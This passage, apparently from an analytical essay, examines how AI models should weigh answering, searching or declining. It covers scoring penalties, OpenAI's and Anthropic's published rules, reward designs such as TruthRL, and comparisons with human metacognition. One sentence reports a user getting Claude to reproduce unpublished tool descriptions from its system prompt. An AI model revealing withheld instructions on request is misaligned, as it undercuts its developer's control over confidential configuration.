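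If the model answers the 30 missed questions from memory, it loses 36 points on them when L = 1, so the classifier is worth using. At L = 3 it loses 72 points, so searching every time is better. But if the model declines all 30, the loss at L = 3 is only 18 points, so an imperfect classifier is much safer to use with a model that declines well.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). The rules here come from the October 2025 edition, and some of the examples may have changed since. According to its release notes, OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false premises, remove outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning, and add a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI trains its models to follow these rules but acknowledges that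 the models in its products don't yet fully do so.

OpenAI's main rule is that an assistant without enough confidence in its answer should use a tool to find out more, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. The assistant should also leave out doubtful details that aren't essential. OpenAI doesn't define "enough" confidence, but it asks for more caution when an error could cause real harm.

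The assistant should mention its doubts whenever they would, or should, affect what the user does. By default it should express them in everyday language rather than percentages. It can say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" when it has one with a decent chance of being wrong. Everyday language is pleasant to read, but "I think" could describe a probability of 0.5 or 0.8, so users who want to apply their own answer threshold have to ask for a number.

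OpenAI also ranks its rules by how easily other instructions can override them. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule on accuracy. The advice on expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", the weakest kind, which context alone can override. A company that asks for very short answers might therefore unintentionally remove expressions of uncertainty.

One of OpenAI's worked examples asks for the MD5 hash of the word "hello". A hash is a string of characters that a fixed formula produces from a piece of text, and this one appears in many programming tutorials. The model may give it from memory, and OpenAI treats adding "If I remember correctly" before the right answer as a minor fault. The model hasn't memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can calculate it. The two cases match the earlier distinction between repeated and rare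 facts, but the model has to recognise which kind it is dealing with.

Giving up too soon also breaks the rules. When a user asks a hard math problem, the reply "This question is too hard for me" is a violation, and so is a confident but wrong solution. A reply that describes two failed attempts and offers to continue has only minor issues.

When a question is ambiguous, the assistant should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience to the user of a clarifying question. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. Only asking which one they mean is a violation. But if someone asks for the roster of "the Giants", which could mean any of three sports teams, the assistant may ask which team, and guessing without any context is a violation. PGGB, which could mean genome software or a film industry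 body, seems closer to the Giants example because its two meanings have nothing in common.

Another of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to write a good rule about searching. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, OpenAI wants the assistant to search the web and report an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025. It marks the answer 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, as a violation because that figure is probably out of date. But the two figures differ by 14%, too much for about two years of growth. They probably come from different methods of estimating the population, so the newer figure may not be better, and a careful researcher would report the disagreement.

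### What the ranking leaves undecided

Kalai and colleagues criticise OpenAI for not giving numbers when it ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The October 2025 text has five levels, still without numbers. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The order alone doesn't determine what an assistant should do. The three sets of scores below are the author's own, and all follow OpenAI's order. The last row gives the best reply and its average score when the assistant's answer has a 0.6 probability of being right.

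| Reply | Scores A | Scores B | Scores C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 | −2 | −0.9 |
| Confident and wrong | −1 | −9 | −1 |
| Best reply at p = 0.6 | Hedged answer (0.28) | No answer (0) | Confident answer (0.20) |

Anyone who turns the ranking into a training reward has to choose numbers, and those numbers set the answer threshold for every user. Two teams could therefore train models on the same ranking and end up with one assistant that guesses freely and another that declines most hard questions.

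The ranking also ignores how long searching takes. A right answer ranks the same whether the assistant gives it immediately or after ten searches, so the ranking can't show when another search is worth the wait.

### Anthropic's written rules

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to admit uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The more detailed rules are in the system prompt, the instructions that Anthropic's apps give the model at the start of every conversation.

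Outsiders can read only part of these instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses with search turned on. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the published text also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, so he asked Claude for an exact copy of them. The public therefore can't read the full instructions on when Claude should search.

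Anthropic's July 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 gives May 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. For facts that may have changed, such as who holds a public office, Anthropic tells Claude to give the latest information it has, warn that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. If Claude isn't certain that something it remembers is true and relevant, it is supposed to say so and suggest turning search on. Anthropic also tells Claude not to confirm or deny claims it can't check about events after May 2026.

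Other rules apply no matter how confident the model is. If a user asks about message limits or prices for Anthropic's products, Claude should say that it doesn't know and give the address of the support site. These details change often and the site should have the current ones, so the user loses little by being sent there.

The strictest rule concerns children's medicines. It appears in an entry dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian-language page for an older model. When someone asks for the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child, Claude should proceed as follows:

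1. If the user has given neither the child's age nor weight, ask for both.
2. If web search is available, find the product's label and check it against an official copy.
3. Report the dose on the label for that child, along with any instruction to ask a doctor.
4. If search isn't available or doesn't find the label, give no number from memory, and refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

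This rule is an extreme case of the minimum penalty for one kind of question, discussed earlier. Even a model that is 99% sure of the dose must not answer from memory. That may frustrate a parent who doesn't have the box to hand, but a small error can seriously harm a toddler. The rule applies only if the user says the medicine is for a child, so it doesn't protect a parent who leaves this out.

The same prompt also covers Claude's search through a list of tools that aren't loaded at the start of a chat, such as those for the user's calendar or location. Anthropic tells the model to treat this search as free and to try it before claiming that it lacks a tool or a piece of personal information. This sets c to 0 in the earlier formula. That is reasonable for a quick look through a list, but the same instruction for web searches would encourage over-searching.

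Anthropic sometimes avoids the choice by writing facts into the prompt. The company suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5 couldn't have learned this in training, so the prompt includes a short account for it to repeat. The prompt also corrects outdated knowledge by telling Claude that an eating disorder helpline no longer operates and naming another. This works well for a few important facts, but the text takes up space in every conversation, and somebody has to notice when it goes out of date.

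All these rules work only if the model follows them. In the over-searching study, a plain warning made models noticeably more likely to decline, but Gemma's response to paraphrased instructions showed how much the wording can matter.

### Three questions under these rules

The table applies the two companies' written rules to a stable fact, a recent one and a private one.

| Question | OpenAI's rules, search available | Anthropic's published rules, search off |
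|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra", with no hedge | "Canberra", with no hedge |
| Who is the royal patron of the Production Guild of Great Britain? | Search, then answer | Give the latest information remembered, warn that it may be outdated, and suggest a search |
| When is my neighbour's birthday? | Say that it doesn't know | Say that it doesn't know, and possibly suggest a search |

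The rules work well for the capital, but for the patron they depend on the model treating the patron as something that can change. If it only recalls that the guild has no patron, it may not search or add a warning.

The neighbour's birthday is harder because an assistant may not know it and may also have to keep it private. OpenAI lists private information among the things that an assistant may be unable to answer definitively. In a separate example, a user demands a yes or no answer about whether a private person's phone number starts with 5. The assistant should decline, because either answer could reveal private information. An assistant that had found the neighbour's birthday might therefore still have to withhold it. A user who is told only "I can't answer that" won't know whether the assistant lacks the date or is withholding it.

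Anthropic's advice to suggest a web search suits the question about the patron but not the one about the birthday. It covers anything the model isn't certain it remembers correctly, and doesn't mention whether a search could find the answer.

### Training a model to choose

Developers can train a model to make the choice, so they don't have to foresee every kind of question. In *Search-R1* (2025), Jin, Zeng and colleagues let a model write search queries whenever it chose while working on a question. The model earned 1 point if its final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. Training then made the model's own text in high-scoring attempts more likely, but not the passages it had retrieved. Nobody had to label which questions needed a search, because the score depended only on the final answer.

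This reward doesn't penalize searches, and it scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know" (c and L are both 0 in the earlier notation). It therefore gives a model no incentive to search less or to decline.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) discouraged searching in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* by multiplying the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks as the model makes more searches. If the factor is 0.9 after one search, and a search gives a 0.95 chance of a right answer, the expected reward for searching is 0.855. The model should then answer from memory if its chance of being right without searching is above 0.855. They reported up to about 70% fewer tool calls, with similar accuracy.

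The multiplication has a drawback for unanswerable questions. It leaves a wrong answer's score at 0 whether the model searched once or ten times, so the search penalty doesn't directly discourage the long, hopeless searches that Xie and colleagues found. Declining still scores 0 as well.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward for declining in *TruthRL*. Their reward is

r = 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining, −1 for a wrong answer

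This is the scoring rule from earlier with L = 1, so the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. Training on a question has four steps:

1. The model attempts the question several times.
2. A grader marks each attempt as right, declined or wrong.
3. Software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
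4. Training makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

The table shows step 3, before the division, for two invented groups of eight attempts.

| Attempts | Reward for a wrong answer | Average | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 2 declined, 4 wrong | 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 right, 2 declined, 4 wrong | −1 | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
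| 5 right, 2 declined, 1 wrong | −1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

Without an extra penalty for wrong answers, training discourages declining as much as answering wrongly. The penalty makes training encourage declining when the model's wrong attempts at a question outnumber its right ones, and discourage it when the model usually gets the question right. Developers don't need to label the questions the model should decline, because its own attempts show which ones they are.

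Wei and colleagues compared this method with training that rewards only right answers. Across four sets of questions, they reported that it reduced false answers by 28.9% and improved a combined measure of truthfulness by 21.1%. The method helped both with and without retrieved documents.

A developer could combine the two ideas by subtracting c for each search, whatever the outcome. With L = 1 and c = 0.1, a model that declines to give an unlisted birthday scores 0 if it declines at once and −0.3 if it searches three times first. If it invents a date after three searches, it scores −1.3. This puts the outcomes in a sensible order, but the developer still has to choose L and c.

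Training also needs questions that are reliably labelled as unanswerable. If the web contains the answer to one of them, training penalises the model for finding it. A model trained with a poor search engine may also learn to give up too early when it uses a better one.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Anthropic lists web search as a setting users can turn on or off in Claude's apps. Users know how much they care about the answer and how long they will wait, which the developer can only guess. But they have to decide before they see the answer, and they don't know how likely the model is to be right. When Claude recommends turning search on, the user has to change the setting and ask again. If Claude gives a fluent wrong answer without a warning, the user has no reason to turn search on and ask again.

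Developers can also change what a setting does after a user has chosen it. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users choose how long a model thinks before it answers. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the "Standard" and "Light" levels for GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the "Extended" level by mistake, so users who had asked for more thinking got less than before until OpenAI corrected this on 4 February.

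Users' preferences can affect the model's caution as well as its speed. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give better answers from web searches, with fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends. It described the changes as a response to user feedback. Some of those caveats were probably useless, but people notice an annoying caveat at once and may never notice a false answer. A developer who relies on such feedback may therefore end up with too low a value of L.

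### Results with and without browsing

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the August 2025 report on the model's safety tests, gives factual error rates with and without browsing. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many other programs that use the model don't search. In the tests, the models wrote long factual answers, and a separate model with web access checked the claims in them. GPT-5 with thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as the older o3, both with and without browsing.

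Results without browsing can vary from one test to another. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. In the later test by Kalai and colleagues, what appears to be the same model had almost the same score at L = 1 but declined 63% of the questions. Different settings or prompts could explain the higher rate of declining.

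OpenAI also reports that some models reach nearly 100% on SimpleQA, presumably by using search. Every question in that test has a known answer, so a high score shows little about what an assistant does when browsing finds nothing. To measure that, a system card would also need results on questions that no search can answer, such as unlisted birthdays.

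## Where the comparison between people and models holds and where it fails

Developers' rules for assistants mostly describe what a careful person would do, such as admitting doubt and looking up facts that may have changed. This approach makes sense if models choose between answering, searching and declining roughly as people do.

### The case for the comparison

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person thinks of a candidate answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it if that probability reaches a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues describe language models in much the same way, and say they took the distinction between forming confidence and acting on it from research on people and animals. People and models both answer less readily when they know a mistake loses points. Both can also become less likely to decline when they have another option, such as getting help or searching.

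The same description fits people and models partly because of the method. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve in which the chance of declining depends on confidence and a threshold, and any system that declines more when its confidence is low will fit that curve to some extent. They make no claim about how the network makes this decision. Their steering experiment, which Koriat and Goldsmith could not have run on their students, is better evidence because changing Gemma's internal state changed how often it declined.

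People and models also both adjust too little to penalties. The students' criterion rose less than the larger penalty required, and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested still declined too rarely at high penalties. But the students were playing for money, while the models only read a sentence about scoring, so a model that declines more is following an instruction rather than trying to avoid a real loss. The questions and the measures of confidence also differed, so we can't tell from these experiments which group responded more.

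The evidence that extra options make people and models decline less often is weaker. Undorf and colleagues found that students said "I don't know" less often when they could also ask for help, and the students chose before receiving any help. In the over-searching study, models had usually read search results before they replied, so the results may have discouraged declining more than the option to search did. In the Minecraft tests, however, one retrieval increased declining, and Ferguson and colleagues found that people with internet access said "I don't know" slightly more often. A fair comparison would offer models a search tool and record what they chose before any results arrived.

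### People and models on the same questions

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 gave people and models the same questions. Participants had to answer every question and say how confident they were, so the results concern monitoring, not the decision to search or decline.

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) ran five of these comparisons. In the fourth, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Four chatbots each answered the same questions 100 times. Both the people and the chatbots predicted their scores beforehand and estimated them afterwards, without being told which answers were right. The last column gives resolution on the same scale as before, where 0.5 means no resolution.

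| Participants | Average score | Predicted score | Score estimated afterwards | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

The people's poor resolution is only weak evidence that they judge their own knowledge badly. Blind guessing would score 11, so they knew almost nothing about these questions, and confidence can't separate knowledge from guesswork when nearly every answer is a guess. In a game of Pictionary, resolution was 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT, which is not a reliable difference. Across all five studies, the models' resolution was better than people's in 10 comparisons, equal in 14 and worse in 4.

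In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about GPT-4, a 2023 model. They asked 87 people general-knowledge questions about Japan and put the same questions to GPT-4 87 times. On open questions, people got 52% right and were 56% confident on average, while GPT-4 got 78% right and was 93% confident. People and GPT-4 had similar resolution on open and two-choice questions. On four-choice questions, resolution was 0.76 for people and 0.40 for GPT-4, which was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

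That 0.40 probably depends on very few questions. GPT-4 got 88% of the 20 four-choice questions right, so it missed two or three in each run. Its score hardly varied between runs, so it probably missed the same ones each time. The people also answered the open questions first and then seem to have been asked about the same facts in multiple-choice form, whereas GPT-4 answered each question separately.

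People and models differ most clearly in how much confidence they express. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people got 66% of yes-or-no questions right and thought they had got 70%, a much smaller gap than in any model of similar accuracy. People who were completely sure were about as overconfident as GPT-4o, but their overconfidence shrank as they became less sure. Models, like people, become more overconfident as tasks get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in models that were 88% confident and 79% right.

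### Judging one's own knowledge

People and models can get similar scores through different processes, but *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes one similarity that may extend to the processes themselves. According to one theory, people feel sure when the answers that come to mind agree with one another. Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in a similar way, by asking it the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used relies on the same idea. But someone has to set up the repeated attempts for the model. Steyvers and Peters suggest that a model may not separately judge its own answer unless prompted to, whereas psychologists usually assume that people do.

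People can also judge how well they did from the experience of answering, such as how easily a name came to mind. Cash and colleagues argue that models almost certainly lack cues of this kind. As evidence, they compare the scores predicted before answering with the scores estimated afterwards, since only the answering came in between. People's estimates were more accurate than their predictions in two of the three studies that measured this, though only marginally in one, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's tended to be less accurate. But people did not improve on the trivia questions in the table, and Claude 3.5 Haiku improved in both studies that included it.

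A model's confidence may also provide little information about that model in particular. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions they had not yet tried. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said yes and another said no, the one that said yes was hardly more likely to do better, and that small advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences in overall performance. Claude's assessments of itself matched Gemini's results as closely as its own.

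A person who has never worked in genomics has some idea that the subject is a gap in their knowledge. A model's claim that it can expand PGGB may only reflect how easy acronyms usually are for language models. However, Moran and Whiting did not test people, and people's feeling of knowing also depends partly on how familiar a question seems. They also asked for a single yes or no, which can hide information. On three of their six benchmarks, a simple statistical program that used the model's reasoning predicted its success better than the model's yes-or-no answer did.

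A model's stated confidence can change even when its knowledge doesn't. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that a model told to answer as a "layman" expressed less confidence than one told to answer as an "expert", regardless of how well it answered. Giving an assistant a modest or authoritative character could therefore change how often it seems to need a search.

### Remembering the source

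People often remember where they learned a fact, which helps them decide whether to trust it. Suppose half of someone's remembered answers come from reference books and are right 95% of the time, while the other half come from conversations and are right 55% of the time. At L = 3, someone who gives every answer scores 0 on average. Someone who remembers the sources can give only the answers from books, and scores an average of 0.4 points per question. They can also go back to the same book, so their search is more likely to succeed.

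A language model's weights contain no record of which document each fact came from. A model may have learned from other texts that a claim appears in a certain book, but it can also generate a plausible reference to a book that doesn't exist.

After a search, a model can name the source and quote the passage because the page is in its context, while a person may soon forget which site they used. Ward (2013) argues in *One with the Cloud* that people who search online can lose track of which facts they already knew and which they found.

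### Keeping what a search finds

A person who looks up PGGB today may still remember it next week, but a model won't, because searching doesn't change its weights. *ChatGPT, extended*, a paper about a chatbot that draws on the works of the philosopher Andy Clark, makes the same distinction between a model's internal memory and the outside store it consults.

A search is more valuable to a person than to a model because the person can remember the result and use it to answer later questions. If ten people ask the same question and each search deducts 0.1 points, a librarian who searches once and remembers the answer loses 0.1 points, while an assistant that searches in ten separate conversations loses 1 point. But the assistant is more likely to notice if the answer changes between the first conversation and the last.

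Developers can save earlier findings in a store for the model to search later. This avoids another web search, but the model still has to search the store and use what it finds. In Deng's experiment, a model with search often failed to report facts that were in the user's history.

People can also try to predict what they will remember. Huff and Ulakci (2025), in *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory*, compared people's predictions about remembering pairs of sentences with those of ChatGPT-based models and concluded that the two differ. Someone who expects to forget an address can write it down, but a model needs a rule or training to determine what it saves, because nothing it reads will stay in its weights.

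### Knowing what may have changed

People keep learning every day, though unevenly, while a model's weights contain nothing from after its training cutoff. If a fact changes after that date, the model's unchanged confidence in what it remembers can become too high.

Suppose a public office changes hands every four years on average, at unpredictable times. A model that rightly gave the holder's name a 95% probability at its training cutoff should give it about 84% six months later and 58% after two years. At L = 3 and with no search tool, it should still answer with the name after six months but not after two years. But because its weights are fixed, the model gives the name the same probability on both dates if the prompt is identical. To adjust, it needs today's date and an estimate of how often the office changes hands.

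Like a model, a sailor who returns after two years without news has outdated knowledge, but the sailor knows how long the voyage lasted and will probably ask what has happened. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* warns of "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that a model lacks but does not recognize as missing. For example, a model could confidently answer a question about a company because it has no information about the merger that made the answer wrong.

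### Who pays for a search

Searching takes a person's own time and effort, and asking somebody else can be embarrassing. These burdens directly affect whether people search or ask. Someone running for a train won't stop to check a trivia answer, and the students in Toulouse asked for less help when a stranger watched.

A model's search uses the developer's computers and the user's time, but the model doesn't wait for the results the way a person does. The computing and the delay affect its choice only if instructions or training make them, so developers need to set the cost of a search, c, deliberately. They can easily get it wrong for a particular user, since a ten-second delay may annoy someone who wants a quick fact but be trivial to someone preparing a legal document.

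People may hide their ignorance because they fear a listener's reaction, and a model can learn similar behaviour from human ratings without having any such fear. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models express too little doubt partly because developers train them on the preferences of people who dislike uncertain answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on human feedback made the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities worse.

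### One policy in many conversations

People differ in how cautious they are, so their mistakes differ. In Yoshizawa and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of average confidence was about 15 percentage points between people but about 1 point between runs of GPT-4. Cash and colleagues warn that repeated conversations with a chatbot are not independent in the way that different people are. A hundred conversations with one model can show precisely how it behaves, but they are closer to testing one person many times than to testing a hundred people.

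This uniformity makes small faults matter more. If an assistant answers 10 million questions a day, a change that adds one false answer per thousand adds 10,000 a day. Users who compare answers may find that they all received the same wrong one and take the agreement as confirmation. Switching to another company's model helps less than asking another person might, because models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

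It also makes faults easier to correct, because developers can use a record of thousands of a model's answers to adjust its confidence in every conversation. Nobody keeps such a record to adjust a person's confidence.

### Transactive memory

In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that couples and other groups form a transactive memory, in which members remember different things and know who knows what. Someone who can't repair a radiator, for example, needs only to remember which friend can. Ward, who was Wegner's student, explains that groups divide the work of remembering by agreement, by relative expertise and by who has access to the information.

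In a 1985 experiment, Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel asked people who had been dating for at least three months to remember a list of trivial information, either with their own partner or with a stranger. The couples remembered more, and each partner remembered mostly things the other did not. This arrangement fails when the partners are apart. In Ward's example, a couple is invited to a party, and one partner remembers the address while the other remembers the dress code.

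A person with a search engine has half of a transactive memory partnership. They know roughly what the engine can find, which they need to know to decide well whether to search. But the engine isn't responsible for remembering a particular subject, and it doesn't correct the person's mistakes unprompted. Ward regards books and filing cabinets as only provisional members of a transactive memory for similar reasons, but thinks the internet may be a full partner because it already holds almost any fact people would want. This argument is weak for private facts, since a search engine can't supply an unlisted friend's birthday, which a couple can remember between them.

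A model fits the theory less well, because pretraining stores facts without regard to what a search engine can supply. The model learns best the facts its training text repeats, and those are usually the easiest to find online as well. The obscure facts it lacks may also be hard to find, so the model and the engine share more gaps than a well-matched couple would. Search helps most with recent facts and with details that appear on only a few pages. Training with a search tool may teach a model which questions to send to the engine, but the engine still has no information about what the model has learned.

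### The extended mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, go further and argue that some outside information is part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does the same job for him as memory for Inga.

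The argument depends on ready access and trust. Otto has the notebook whenever he needs it, finds the entry easily and accepts it without checking. He also wrote the entries himself.

A phone with a good connection gives most people ready access to the web, but they shouldn't trust every page a search returns. The phone's contact list is more like Otto's notebook. Access to an assistant's search tool is often unreliable, because users and developers can switch it off. The assistant also shouldn't trust every result. Kimi-K2 relied too readily on what it found when it gave a location for Atlantis. A store of the user's own notes is closer to Otto's notebook, provided that the model reads them properly.

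One objection is that a notebook is too easy to lose. Clark and Chalmers reply that the brain also stops working normally during sleep or intoxication, so the information only has to be generally there when needed. Another objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers think this description adds a pointless step, since Otto uses the notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers the claim that a notebook can hold somebody's beliefs more contentious than the claim that a device such as a calculator can be part of somebody's thinking.

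People deciding whether to search benefit from judging separately how likely they are to remember the answer and how likely they are to find it. Treating answers they could find as answers they already know might encourage the overconfidence that Ward describes.

Other critics say that thoughts have meaning of their own, while notes have meaning only because people interpret them. Even if this distinguishes Otto's brain from his notebook, it may not distinguish a model's weights from its document store, because both may get their meaning from people. The extended mind argument also starts from Inga, who clearly has beliefs. It can suggest that a model's weights and its store should be treated alike, but it can't establish that either contains beliefs.

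### Using the comparison in design

Developers can use methods from psychology to find out whether an assistant's false answers come from poor resolution, overconfidence or too low a threshold for answering. Each problem needs a different fix. Steyvers and Peters report that rewarding a model for accurately conveying its uncertainty to a listener improved the resolution of its stated confidence. Training can also improve people's resolution.

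Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's confidence reflects the structure of its output rather than any real monitoring of uncertainty. They tested only one old model, which is too little evidence to settle this for models in general, and Kumaran and colleagues' steering results count against the strongest version of their view. Cash and colleagues raise the possibility that models merely repeat how people express confidence in the training text. If so, a phrase like "I'm fairly sure" might reflect how people usually discuss a subject more than whether the answer is right.

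These doubts are a good reason to test a human strategy on a model before building it into a product. People often judge their performance on a task better after doing it than before, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates were worse afterward in several of Cash and colleagues' tests. Searching again when unsure is another sensible human habit. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence fell when information was missing but did not respond properly when the evidence conflicted. If a developer told that model to search whenever its confidence dropped, it would look for a missing test result but might not check two contradictory ones.
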